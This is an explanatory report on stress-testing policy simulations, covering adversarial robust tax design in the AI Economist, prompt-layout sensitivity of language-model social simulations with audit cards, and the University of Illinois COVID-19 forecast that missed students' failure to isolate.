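If the four combinations are equally likely, attention accounts for 50 percent of the variance and patience for 43 percent, so a pilot should investigate both. The other 7 percent comes from their interaction, since together they lower the forecast by less than the sum of their separate effects. But a setting that shifts the forecasts for every policy equally adds to the variance without affecting the choice between policies. To compare two policies, analysts should therefore apply the measure to the difference between the policies' scores.

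Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with a candidate policy. The analyst runs it through many cases, looks for a simple description of the ones where it fails, revises the policy and repeats. Collecting the car tax at purchase fails when people give little weight to a deferred tax, whether from impatience or inattention. The ministry might then test a version in which buyers pay half at purchase and half later. The ministry needn't agree on probabilities before it starts. It can first find out which cases would change its decision and then discuss how likely they are.

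Worst-case search uses an algorithm to find the behaviour that would do the most damage, then looks for the policy that performs best against it. It can find failures that sampling would miss, but the analyst has to limit what the simulated people can do, or the algorithm will choose implausible behaviour, such as everyone refusing to work.

### The AI Economist's simulated economy

A detailed example of worst-case search uses the simulated economy that Zheng and colleagues built for the AI Economist. In its basic version, four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid, gathering and trading wood and stone. They use one unit of each to build a house, which earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. The simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, another learning program, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. The workers share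 the revenue equally.

A worker with C coins who has done a total amount of labour L has utility

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

The number η controls both how quickly extra coins lose their value and how much a worker dislikes risk. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.23. Building a house counts as 2.1 units of labour and gathering as 0.21.

Small changes in η can change what a worker does. Consider a worker with 500 coins who could earn 10 more after tax from another house. At an η of 0.23 the coins are worth about 2.4, which is more than the labour of building. At 0.27 they are worth about 1.9, so the worker stops. (This ignores the cost of materials.)

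The planner has its own reward. In the version that matters here it maximises

welfare = equality × total coins

Equality is 1 − G × N / (N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is one if everybody has the same amount and zero if one worker has everything. Welfare is equality times the total number of coins. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, welfare is about 67. If a tax leaves them with 30, 35, 40 and 75, total coins fall by a tenth, but welfare doubles to about 133. This formula puts a lot of weight on equality, and a stress test that changed only the workers' behaviour would not show how much the recommendation depends on the choice of formula.

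Training starts without taxes. The workers then face almost random tax rates, so they learn to respond to many different ones before the planner begins to optimise. In a simpler economy where people make one decision each, the planner found nearly the same taxes as Saez's formula, which is known to be optimal there. In the full economy, its taxes produced 12 percent more welfare than the formula's with four workers and 8.6 percent more with ten.

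Saez's formula sets the marginal tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) e(z))

Here G(z) is the weight that the planner gives to people earning more than z (not the Gini index), a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution, and e(z) is the elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 with an ordinary regression on the simulated data, but found that welfare was highest when the formula used a value of about 3. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 22 to 8 percent.

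The mismatch arises mainly because the formula treats workers' responses as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder reduces its demand for wood and stone, which lowers the incomes of workers in much lower brackets. A stress test should therefore also include trade, since varying each worker's tastes separately would miss this effect.

### Workers who forgo at most ε

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *ERMAS*, tried to make the planner's taxes robust to workers whose rewards differ from the simulated ones. Their revised 2023 version explains the idea with a game attributed to Samuelson. A leader chooses between T and B, and a follower responds with L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

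| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses T | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| Leader chooses B | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

A follower who maximises its payoff will choose L, so the leader's best choice is T. But if the follower chooses R instead, it loses only 1 while the leader loses 50. B is therefore the safer choice if the follower might forgo as much as 1. If the follower can choose at random, a much smaller loss is enough to make T worse than B. The follower only has to play R slightly more than 2 percent of the time, which lowers its average payoff by about 0.02.

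Zhao and colleagues therefore limit how much of its own reward each worker may forgo. A pattern of behaviour x is allowed if no worker i could gain more than ε by switching to some alternative y while the others carry on:

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) − ε for every y

Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium. The uncertainty set contains all such patterns, and the planner looks for the tax with the highest welfare under the worst of them. The 2023 version also lets workers coordinate through a shared signal, which makes the set larger.

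Limiting the lost reward often makes more sense than limiting the change in behaviour. In the car example, the forecast was 60 percent instead of the correct 38 percent, but this difference corresponded to a loss of only about 0.10 in reward. A test that let purchases change by at most five percentage points would have excluded the true behaviour.

To use the method, an analyst must translate uncertainty about the reward into a value for ε. Suppose the true reward u* never differs from the simulated reward u by more than g. A person who chooses x because it is best under the true reward has u*(x) ≥ u*(y) for every alternative y. Then

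u(x) ≥ u*(x) − g ≥ u*(y) − g ≥ u(y) − 2g

The errors can make x look g worse than it is and y look g better, so ε has to be 2g. For example, suppose the simulation values working at 10 and resting at 7, and each figure may be off by 2. The true values could be 8 and 9, in which case the person rests. Under the simulated reward, this person forgoes 3 by resting, so an ε of 4 includes the behaviour but an ε of 2 would exclude it.

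Proposition 1 of the 2023 version gives different constants. It requires ε to be at least g to allow for an error in the reward, and at least 2p to allow for people who know what they want but fall short of achieving it by up to p. The factor of 2 appears to be on the wrong term. An ε of p covers the shortfall by definition, whereas an error in the reward needs 2g, as part of the paper's proof implies. The proposition also takes the larger of the two allowances, but they add up to 2g + p if the same person has both faults.

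In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues recommend the expected error in the reward as a starting value for ε, but the derivation requires twice that. ε must also account for error over the whole simulation. If the reward can be wrong by g every year indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.95, the total error can reach 20g, so ε has to be 40g. An ε that large may make the worst case too extreme to be useful for choosing a tax.

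### Paying workers to hurt the planner

The algorithm finds damaging behaviour by changing what the workers are rewarded for. During training, worker i receives

(λᵢ × own reward − planner's reward) / (1 + λᵢ)

λ starts at 20 in the tax experiments, which means a worker cares twenty times as much about its own reward as about reducing welfare. As λ falls, the worker becomes more willing to give up its own reward to hurt the planner.

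To keep the sacrifice near ε, the algorithm regularly copies each worker and briefly trains the copy on the worker's own reward alone. The copy's improvement estimates how much reward the original is giving up. λ should rise when this estimate is above ε and fall when it is below. The published update rule moves λ in the opposite direction, which would push workers further past the limit. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reusing the method should check the released code. While the workers train, the planner learns, more slowly, to set taxes that work well against them.

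Zhao and colleagues first tested the search in a small game with a planner that couldn't act. As they raised ε, the players gave up more of their own reward and the planner's reward fell, as intended. When they fixed λ instead of adjusting it, the search missed some of the damaging outcomes. They also trained a planner on random changes to the players' rewards, but this gave no meaningful robustness. Even a small game had 2,304 numbers to change.

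The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. A copy trained briefly may not reach the largest possible gain, so the original may be forgoing more than ε. The search can also settle on behaviour that is only moderately harmful. The 2023 paper provides another algorithm that, for some games, is guaranteed to come within a known factor of the worst case, but there is no known way to run it on the tax economy.

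### Six simulated populations

Zhao and colleagues tested a tax planner by keeping it fixed and training new workers from scratch with a different reward, such as another value of η. The 2023 version reports welfare in six simulated populations. The table summarises the results under two criteria.

| Tax | Largest regret | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Robust tax | 37 | 131 |
| US federal schedule | 51 | 121 |
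| Original AI Economist | 66 | 123 |
| Saez formula | 86 | 127 |

The robust tax comes first under both criteria, but the order of the other three is reversed. Without the robust tax, a government would choose the federal schedule to limit its largest regret, or the Saez formula to get the highest guaranteed welfare. The four taxes differ by only 10 points in lowest welfare. Welfare reached 683 in one population, so the largest regret probably depends mostly on high-earning populations, and the lowest welfare on low-earning ones. Measuring regret as a percentage might change the order again.

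According to the caption, the robust tax is within standard error of the best. But in one population it scored 646 ± 6, while the best tax scored 683 ± 7. This gap of 37, the robust tax's largest regret, is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is clearly more than noise. Still, a 5 percent loss isn't terrible for a tax designed to work across many populations.

Zhao and colleagues also report that their method improves welfare by up to 15 percent, but they don't name the baseline. One comparison in the table matches that figure, with welfare of 375 under the robust tax and 326 under no tax. If this is the source, the 15 percent is the gain over no tax and doesn't measure the gain over the original AI Economist. No tax is also fairly easy to beat under this welfare formula, because an untaxed economy has the lowest equality.

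Some training and test runs did not converge, so Zhao and colleagues kept only the best three of every nine test runs. If results are normally distributed, the best three of nine average about one standard deviation above the true mean. This overstates performance most for taxes whose results vary a lot from run to run, and it makes the reported standard errors too small. Because a government can't discard bad outcomes, dropping the worst runs is a particular problem in a study of worst cases.

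The robust method also had an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues chose its nine models from up to 15 candidates by their performance on a population with an η of 0.27. They chose ε in the same way. That population is one of the six in the table, so it isn't an independent test of the robust tax.

In the 2021 experiments, the robust tax beat the original AI Economist even at an η of 0.23, the value the original was trained for. The original was therefore not the best possible tax for those workers, and at least part of the improvement may come from better optimisation rather than robustness. The original was still brittle by comparison. It beat the Saez formula at 0.23, but not when η was below 0.22 or above 0.28.

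The selected value of ε was 30, and we can estimate what range of tastes it covers. Raising η from 0.23 to 0.27 lowers a worker's utility from 500 coins by about 28, and the drop shrinks to almost nothing for small amounts. Adding a constant to utility doesn't affect behaviour, so the analyst can centre these differences, which leaves an error of at most 14 either way and requires an ε of 28. Ignoring discounting, an ε of 30 therefore covers this change for workers who never hold more than about 500 coins. The experiments don't show whether real people differ from the simulated workers by more than this.

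### Uncertain dynamics and other extensions

The dynamics under a policy can also be uncertain, such as how often borrowers will default under a debt moratorium. In a robust Markov game, every player prepares for the worst transition probabilities within some distance of the estimated ones. If the estimated risk of default is 10 percent and the allowed total variation distance is 0.1, the players plan for any risk up to 20 percent.

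Such games are hard to solve when there are many players. Each worker in the AI Economist's economy has 50 possible actions, so four workers have 6.25 million possible combinations of actions. *Sample Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues) shows that the amount of data needed unavoidably grows with the number of combinations when players have to learn by interacting with the world. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by assuming access to a simulator that can be sampled freely, which policy analysts usually have, and by using a different uncertainty set, based on the combined behaviour of the other players.

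However, robust Markov games assume that every player is cautious. A government stress-testing a tax wants to prepare for the worst, but it has no reason to assume that taxpayers do the same. Using these methods unchanged would fix the simulated people's attitude to risk, which is the kind of assumption a stress test should vary.

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a larger simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They report that errors in the simulation make policies optimised on it noticeably less effective. Training against an adversary made the policies more robust, including to kinds of error that weren't used in training. This is encouraging, because analysts can't list every way a simulation might be wrong. As in the tax experiments, though, both the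 errors and the people were simulated.

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the AI Economist by removing all the information its planner used to adjust taxes, such as workers' wealth and market prices. The planner's performance didn't change, so a fixed tax schedule may do just as well in that economy. In two of three other simulated environments, the AI Economist's method did no better than a simple algorithm that usually repeats the best policy so far and occasionally tries another. Fixed schedules are also much easier to stress-test, because the analyst can score each one in every case and put the results in a table that a ministry can read.

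### Does adaptation answer the Lucas critique?

Workers in the AI Economist change their decision rules when tax rates change, which is a real improvement over simulations that hold behaviour fixed. Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist therefore "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is half right, because they wrote the workers' reward by hand, including η and the labour costs. They roughly calibrated the labour costs and skills so that workers had to be strategic and the income distribution resembled that of the United States in 2018.

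One income distribution is weak evidence about what people want, because many combinations of skills, disutility of labour and η could produce a similar distribution but imply different responses to a new tax. The household's hand-written reward in the savings example had the same problem. Lucas wanted models based on features of people that stay the same when a policy changes, whereas an invented number stays the same only because it is fixed in the code.

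Simulations of this kind now commonly let people adapt. *ADAGE* (2025) uses a similar two-level design, in which households choose how much to consume and save, and a government sets the average level of tax and how steeply it rises with income. The learned taxes improved welfare considerably, but they were compared with no tax at all. The fact that simulated households adapt doesn't show that they want what real households want.

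Zheng and colleagues don't present their taxes as ready for use, and they call for simulations calibrated to real data and for policies that are robust to the remaining errors. An analyst could do both by inferring the workers' reward from real choices, estimating how wrong it might be, and setting ε to at least twice that error. Zhao and colleagues built a method for handling an error of a given size, but they chose the size by trying several values on simulated workers rather than estimating it from real choices. The earlier trials with paid participants didn't include the robust tax.

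## Testing simulations in which language models play the people

Zheng and colleagues wrote down a formula for what their simulated workers wanted, so anyone could change η and see whether the recommended tax changed too. When a language model plays the people, there is usually no such formula. Their wants depend on the model's training and its instructions, and rewriting the instructions can change what they do.

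### How a language model plays a person

The analyst starts with a persona, a short description of someone's age, income, views or goals. The analyst also supplies a memory, a record of what has happened to this person so far, because the model retains nothing between calls. A prompt combines the persona and the memory with a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. The model returns an action and often a reason. In a simulation with several people, each answer is added to the other people's prompts in the next round.

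To simulate the household that decides how much to save, a researcher could describe a couple with a mortgage, announce next year's supplement and ask the model what they will do. The researcher doesn't specify a discount factor or solve a Bellman equation. The model produces a plausible answer based on its training, first on a huge amount of human writing and then to follow instructions.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked four models without personas to divide money between themselves and another player. Llama 3 was mostly selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximise the total. None chose like the human subjects in the original experiment, although the training data almost certainly included that experiment. When the prompt added a persona that served as a hand-written reward, by stating that the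 player cared only about fairness, efficiency or their own payoff, the models nearly always complied.

### A household that can read the announcement

Horton and colleagues argue that economists can use these simulated people much as they use the rational individual of economic theory, by giving them resources, information and preferences and seeing what they do. The main advantage they claim is flexibility. A fitted economic model works only with the variables it was built for, whereas a language model can respond to any situation that someone can describe. Its training text also includes countless people discussing what to do when prices rise. (All three have a financial interest in the company behind the software they recommend.)

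If they are right, the Lucas critique should apply less to such agents than to a copy of one population's past behaviour. A simulated household can respond to the supplement as soon as it is described in the prompt, and the training text may include precedents from elsewhere for a tax cut that has none in Denmark.

One of their simulations can be compared with a measured policy effect. Horton had previously assigned minimum wages at random to employers in an online labour market. Employers hired nearly as often as before but chose more productive workers. In the simulation, 43 language models each chose between two dishwashers. One had a year's experience and asked for $12 to $17 an hour, and the other had none and asked for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to $15. On average, the minimum wage increased the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour and their experience by about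 a month. When the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage, the increases were $1.98 and about three months.

The direction of the results matches the field experiment, but the set-up almost guarantees that. With a one-line program that hires the cheaper applicant, or the more experienced one if they cost the same, the hired worker's wage rises by $2.17 and experience by four months. With a program that always hires the more experienced applicant, the wage rises by $1.00 and experience doesn't change. The models' averages lie between the two. The simulated employers also had to hire someone, so the simulation couldn't test whether a minimum wage reduces hiring, which is what most governments would want to know.

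A test on new games is more informative. Horton and colleagues found the mixture of selfish, efficient and fair personas that best reproduced human choices in simple games. For GPT-4o, it was 53 percent selfish, 37 percent efficient and 10 percent fair. They then used the mixtures to predict human choices in two-stage games. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas, so the typical error fell from 43 to 31 percentage points. This is a real improvement, but guessing 50 percent every time would give a lower mean squared error, 0.083, if the human percentages were spread evenly between 0 and 100.

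A simulated household that can read an announcement can therefore react to it, but not necessarily by the right amount. Language models can also fail in a more basic way, by changing their behaviour when the policy stays the same and only the layout of the prompt differs.

### One persona in three layouts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four model families in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The persona always described a competitive player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, but its format varied between prose, a bulleted list and a table.

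Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 percent with the bulleted one. Under the softmax rule with unit noise, the inferred value of cooperating relative to defecting drops from 4.0 to −1.2, even though the payoffs and stated goal are the same. An analyst who inferred rewards from the two sets of choices would think they came from very different people.

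The layouts don't match word for word. The prose puts staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list makes it a separate instruction. But the table uses almost the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97 percent of the time with the table, so the change in wording can't explain the collapse by itself.

To find out what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed opponents. One copied the model's previous move, one chose at random, one always cooperated and one always defected. They measured sensitivity as the size of the change in cooperation when the layout changes, averaged over the four opponents. The table compares this, in percentage points, with the change when two copies of the model play each other.

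| Model | Prose to bullets, fixed opponents | Prose to bullets, two copies | Prose to table, fixed opponents | Prose to table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing prose to bullets in three model families. The researchers call this a butterfly effect, since one player's unexpected defection can provoke retaliation for the rest of the game. But interaction dampened the same effect in DeepSeek, and it almost eliminated the effect of changing prose to a table in GPT-5.2. Testing simulated people one at a time can therefore overestimate or underestimate how sensitive a whole simulated society will be.

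The prompts, as well as the interaction, may have contributed to these differences. In the games between copies, the prompt described the opponent as another model with the same instructions. In the other games, it described the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy. A model might cooperate more because it has read that it faces a copy of itself.

Describing the game in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with a standard description. Cooperation under the standard description was therefore at most 80.7 percent, though the same prose persona had produced 98.2 percent in the main experiment. Apparently even two neutral descriptions of the same game can produce quite different results.

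### From a game to a social network

In a second experiment, 100 simulated users discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds on a fixed network. Each user had an unchanging opinion and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues wrote the users' profiles either as bullets or as prose.

With GPT-5.2, users chose the same type of action under both layouts 99.7 percent of the time, but they chose the same person to respond to only 55.1 percent of the time. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counts users who responded to nobody under both layouts as mismatches. Prose profiles led to more responses to people with other opinions and lowered assortativity by 0.194. Assortativity is 1 when people interact only with those who agree with them and 0 when they mix at random. Prose also lowered the share of GPT-5.2's interactions that were between like-minded users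 by 5.1 percentage points, but it raised DeepSeek's share by 7.2 points.

These effects are large compared with the effects of changes a platform might consider. Doubling the number of posts in each user's feed changed GPT-5.2's assortativity by only 0.001. An analyst who compared two feeds but wrote the profiles differently for each would mostly measure the effect of the profiles.

### An audit card for a car tax

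Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a taxonomy of things to vary before drawing conclusions. These include details of presentation, such as layout, wording, instruction order and memory format, and choices in the simulation's design, such as the model, the mix of people and the rules for who meets whom. An accompanying audit card applies the taxonomy to a specific claim. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had already argued that policy claims need the strictest audits, because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

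Suppose the finance ministry simulates car buyers with a language model, and the results suggest that collecting the tax at purchase would hardly reduce sales. With invented results, the card might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| State the claim | Collecting the tax at purchase instead of a year later lowers the share of households that buy by less than 5 points. The ministry will use this to decide whether to change the tax. |
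| Sort the changes to test | Should make no difference: layout of the persona, order of the answers, choice of model. May make a real difference: household income, how long buyers expect the tax to last. |
| Register the test in advance | Simulate both taxes in every version, with 10,000 answers each. The claim survives if the 95 percent interval for the drop stays below 5 points in every version. |
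| Report the results | The drop is 2 points with prose personas, 3 with bullets and 22 with a table. |
| Limit the claim | Implementation-sensitive: the conclusion depends on the layout of the persona. |

The other possible verdicts are robust, scope-limited (the claim holds only under some realistic conditions) and inconclusive.

The third row includes both taxes in every version because a policy claim is about the difference between their effects. Suppose the share of buyers falls from 62 to 60 percent with prose and from 48 to 45 percent with bullets. The layout changes the sales forecast by about 15 points, but the claim still holds because the forecasts for both taxes shift by similar amounts. With the table layout, the share falls from 63 to 41 percent, and the claim fails. Ye and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their experiments show that layout affects behaviour but not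 whether it affects the response to a policy.

There is some evidence that differences can be more stable than levels. Horton and colleagues asked simulated people with various political views whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated the question in ten languages, in ten new scenarios, and in ten more that a language model had written to try to overturn the result. Right-wing personas were more tolerant of price rises than left-wing ones in every set. Differences between neighbouring groups were less stable, and in the translated versions liberals were more tolerant than moderates.

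The card relies heavily on the analyst's judgement, especially about what should make no difference. In their audit of the social network, Ye and colleagues included users' activity rates in that category, although real people differ in how often they log on. Moving an item to the other category can turn an implementation-sensitive claim into a scope-limited one, which sounds much better. Registering the categories in advance at least prevents analysts from choosing them to suit the results.

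A robust verdict also isn't evidence of how real people would behave. If every layout had given a drop of 2 points, the claim would pass the audit, but sales would fall from 62 to 38 percent if real buyers were as impatient as those in the earlier example.

### Do the simulated people match real ones?

Horton and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which language models predicted the results of surveys and experiments they had never seen. Other comparisons are less encouraging. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 tests from 15 studies of how people think and act when their data are at risk. One test is whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models did not reliably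 score higher.

A score of 50 is worse than it sounds. In the tests of attitudes, it means that the simulated average is a full standard deviation away from the human one. In the eleven tests of behaviour, it means that the simulated people didn't respond to the experiment at all. For these tests, Li and colleagues divide the rate of some behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other. If the ratio r is between 1 and 100, the score is

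50 + 50 × log(r) / log(100)

The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. If 70 percent of people disclose something on the casual site and 50 percent on the formal one, a simulation that reproduces both figures scores only 54. A simulation in which 70 percent disclose on one site and 1 percent on the other scores 96. The researchers report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests when the prompt asks the model to reason with limited attention and weigh privacy against benefits. A score that high requires a behaviour to be at least 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. These simulations get the direction right but may greatly exaggerate the effect, so a government that relied on them could expect far too much from its policy.

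More capable models can also be too rational. In another of Horton and colleagues' simulations, simulated people valued gambles. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek often gave the mathematically correct answer, and they made typically human errors most clearly when the persona was "very bad at math". An analyst can add that description to personas, but needs human data to know how many should have it.

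### Exploring emergencies instead of forecasting them

Some researchers defend these simulations as a way to explore what might happen, without claiming that they forecast it. Horton and colleagues compare them to economic theory, which can help researchers decide what to look for but still needs confirmation from real data. The most detailed case from policy practice is in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), which reports on 16 months spent with a university's emergency-preparedness team.

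The team rejected the first prototype, which simulated rumours spreading online, because nobody could check it against real conversations. They chose instead to simulate the evacuation of the stadium during the graduation ceremony, since they could watch the crowd leave each year. Watching it, they noticed that their simulation had left out the students' relatives and friends, who made up more than half of the crowd. Students looking for them caused the worst congestion. Adding them brought the simulation to about 13,000 people.

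They then simulated emergencies. With an extra exit open, it took 23.0 percent less time for 80 percent of people to leave, while moving the coordinators hardly helped. The team adopted two other proposals, on training coordinators and on distinguishing between types of emergency, and sent the proposal for an extra exit to a feasibility review.

The 23 percent is a forecast that no emergency has tested. Li and colleagues found that the team was willing to trust the simulation about emergencies once it had matched an ordinary ceremony. This is understandable but risky, because the way people leave a ceremony at leisure reveals little about how they would react to a bomb threat. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. It chose where people wanted to go and what they told each other, but ordinary rules moved them through the stadium, so a conventional crowd model might have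 recommended the same exit.

A later system better supports using simulation for exploration. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) let five professionals from one such team change a simulation of 12,278 people while it was running, and ask simulated individuals why they had acted as they did. One participant noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium to reach one, even with a gunman present. The team had never raised this in its discussion exercises. The finding is useful even if the simulated behaviour is wrong, because anyone can check the ramp's location on a map.

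The participants also noticed failures. In the active-shooter scenario, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups because they tried to agree on a plan before running. Another participant found the simulated people's answers too much alike. Using these simulations to explore ideas works well when experts can recognise implausible behaviour or check an idea in some other way. It doesn't justify ranking evacuation plans by simulated casualties, especially when the simulated crowd doesn't flee realistically.

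### Policies optimised inside the simulator

In *PolicySim*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use simulated users to optimise a social platform's policies before the platform tries them on real users. They trained a small language model on Twitter data from 2020 to imitate users. A learning algorithm then chose which posts to recommend and was rewarded for friendly interactions between users who disagreed. In a separate experiment, it limited the spread of a false story by controlling whose posts others could see.

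The table compares the algorithm with no optimisation and with two standard alternatives. Epsilon-greedy usually repeats what has worked best and occasionally tries something else, while UCB favours options whose value is still uncertain. Average stance on the topic under discussion, anti-abortion legislation, runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean support.

| Policy | Interactions across viewpoints | Toxicity | Average stance | Misinformation |
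|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 24% |

These results show that the algorithm can find policies that score well with the simulated users. On misinformation, though, it was only two points better than the much simpler epsilon-greedy. Huang and colleagues also say that the optimised policy reduced the spread of opinions, but the standard deviation was 0.48 with it and 0.47 without. Average support for the legislation rose considerably. The algorithm's reward didn't account for this, but a platform would be unwise to ignore a recommendation policy's effect on its users' opinions about abortion.

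The results don't show that real users would respond the same way, because the policies were trained and scored in the same simulator. When Huang and colleagues compared individual actions with real data, their simulated users matched 65.6 percent of real users' actions, compared with 60.6 percent for the same language model without the extra training. The standard deviation over five runs was about 20 points or more for both, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They compared simulated opinion over time with the trajectory they expected after several news events, not with measured opinion.

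Even a perfect match with past actions would be weak evidence of how real users would respond to the optimised policy. The policy works by showing people many posts they disagree with. If real users rarely saw such posts in 2020, the training data contain little evidence of how they would react. The optimiser may also have exploited quirks of the simulated users. Rerunning all four policies with the profiles rewritten in another layout would be an easy check for this. A small randomised trial on the real platform would be much more informative.

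### Fitting a reward to language-model agents

PolicySim does fit a kind of reward. The second stage of its training, direct preference optimisation, takes what a real user did, y⁺, and an alternative generated by the model, y⁻. It then raises the value of

log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where r(y) = β log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π is the probability that the model produces a response, π₀ is that probability before this stage, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. For two options, σ of the difference in reward is the softmax probability of choosing the first. The method therefore treats r as the user's reward and fits it to the data.

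But the user never chose between the two responses, because the language model wrote the second one. So r mainly captures how real users' posts differ from the model's, much like an unrestricted classifier in adversarial IRL. PolicySim's training also does not separate what users want from the recommendations they received in 2020.

The persona mixtures of Horton and colleagues are closer to an inferred reward, because real choices determine each persona's share, but the three rewards are still written by hand. An analyst could instead infer the reward from choice data, calculate each household's decision from it, and use the language model only to read the announcement. For the car tax, the model would extract how much is due and when, and the analyst could check those answers under many wordings of the announcement. The discount factor would then be an explicit number that the analyst could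 estimate, vary and test against a pilot.

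## How robustness claims fail, and what a report should state

An analyst can turn every assumption into a number, vary them all, find that the same policy keeps coming first, and still give bad advice. This can happen in at least five ways. Most leave a sign that someone outside the team could notice, and preventing each one takes effort.

### A behaviour that the model left out

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign reopened its campus in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Students had to wear masks, take a saliva test twice a week and isolate if they tested positive. A team led by the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld and the engineer Ahmed Elbanna had built an agent-based model of about 46,000 people moving between classes, cafés, bars and parties. On 21 August, according to Illinois Newsroom's *U Of I Officials* (2020), Goldenfeld forecast about 700 cases for the semester,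 including 200 students who would arrive already infected. He expected 20,000 cases within about a month if there were no rapid testing and isolation. He said the model made "conservative worst-case assumptions" about parties and large gatherings.

The campus had more than 1,800 cases by mid-September, according to Knight's *College Professors Made Models Showing How Bad COVID-19 Would Be on Campus* (2020). By 20 November it had more than 3,800, over five times the forecast, according to WOSU's *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic* (2020).

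The modellers had expected parties, and Deccan Herald's *University of Illinois had a Covid-19 plan but students partied on* reports that more than 7,000 simulated students went to one three times a week. But none of them went to a party after testing positive. "What is not in the models is that students will actually fail to isolate," Goldenfeld told reporters on 2 September. Elbanna gave the same explanation in The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions* (2020). He thought slow test results had also contributed, but probably less than students' behaviour. The University of Illinois College of Veterinary Medicine's *COVID Lessons Learned from College Campuses* reports that some students also ignored calls from contact tracers, and a few deliberately caught the virus to "get it over with".

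A small group can have a large effect if its members break the rules where it does the most harm. In the campus model described in *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022), an infected person gives off nearly 40 times as much virus per hour at a party as in a class. Suppose that 90 percent of infected students isolate and infect 0.2 others each, while the remaining 10 percent carry on as before. If those 10 percent infect 3 people each, infected students infect an average of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48 others, and the outbreak dies out. If they infect 10 each, the average rises to 1.18 and the outbreak grows, even though the compliance rate is still 90 percent.

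This is why lowering the compliance rate in the simulation would not have been enough. With everyone complying, the model predicted that each case would lead to an average of 0.19 others under the full programme. Ranoa and colleagues also report a run with 60 percent compliance, which gave 0.5. At that rate, 200 infected arrivals lead to 200 / (1 − 0.5) = 400 cases, so anyone relying on this run would not have expected 3,800 cases. When the team compared the model with the real epidemic in October, they estimated that compliance had generally been between 50 and 70 percent, depending on how many infections came in from outside. In the real epidemic, each case often led to an average of 0.75 to 0.85 others, and to more than one during four periods of the semester.

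The university's plan did better than its forecast. On 2 September it restricted undergraduates to essential activities for two weeks, and the share of positive tests fell from a peak of 2.86 percent to 0.25 percent by 12 September. Nobody on campus died of COVID-19 or went to hospital with it that autumn. Ranoa and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so they can't say which measures produced these results.

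Rebecca Smith, an epidemiologist on the team, told WOSU that the modelling was meant to compare scenarios, not to make a firm prediction. The model had shown, for example, that testing once a week would be too slow, which may well have been right. But Goldenfeld gave reporters a number, and after students' first week back on campus he said it still held, according to IPM Newsroom's *U Of I Launches COVID-19 Database*. The public had little way of knowing that the comparison was more reliable than the number.

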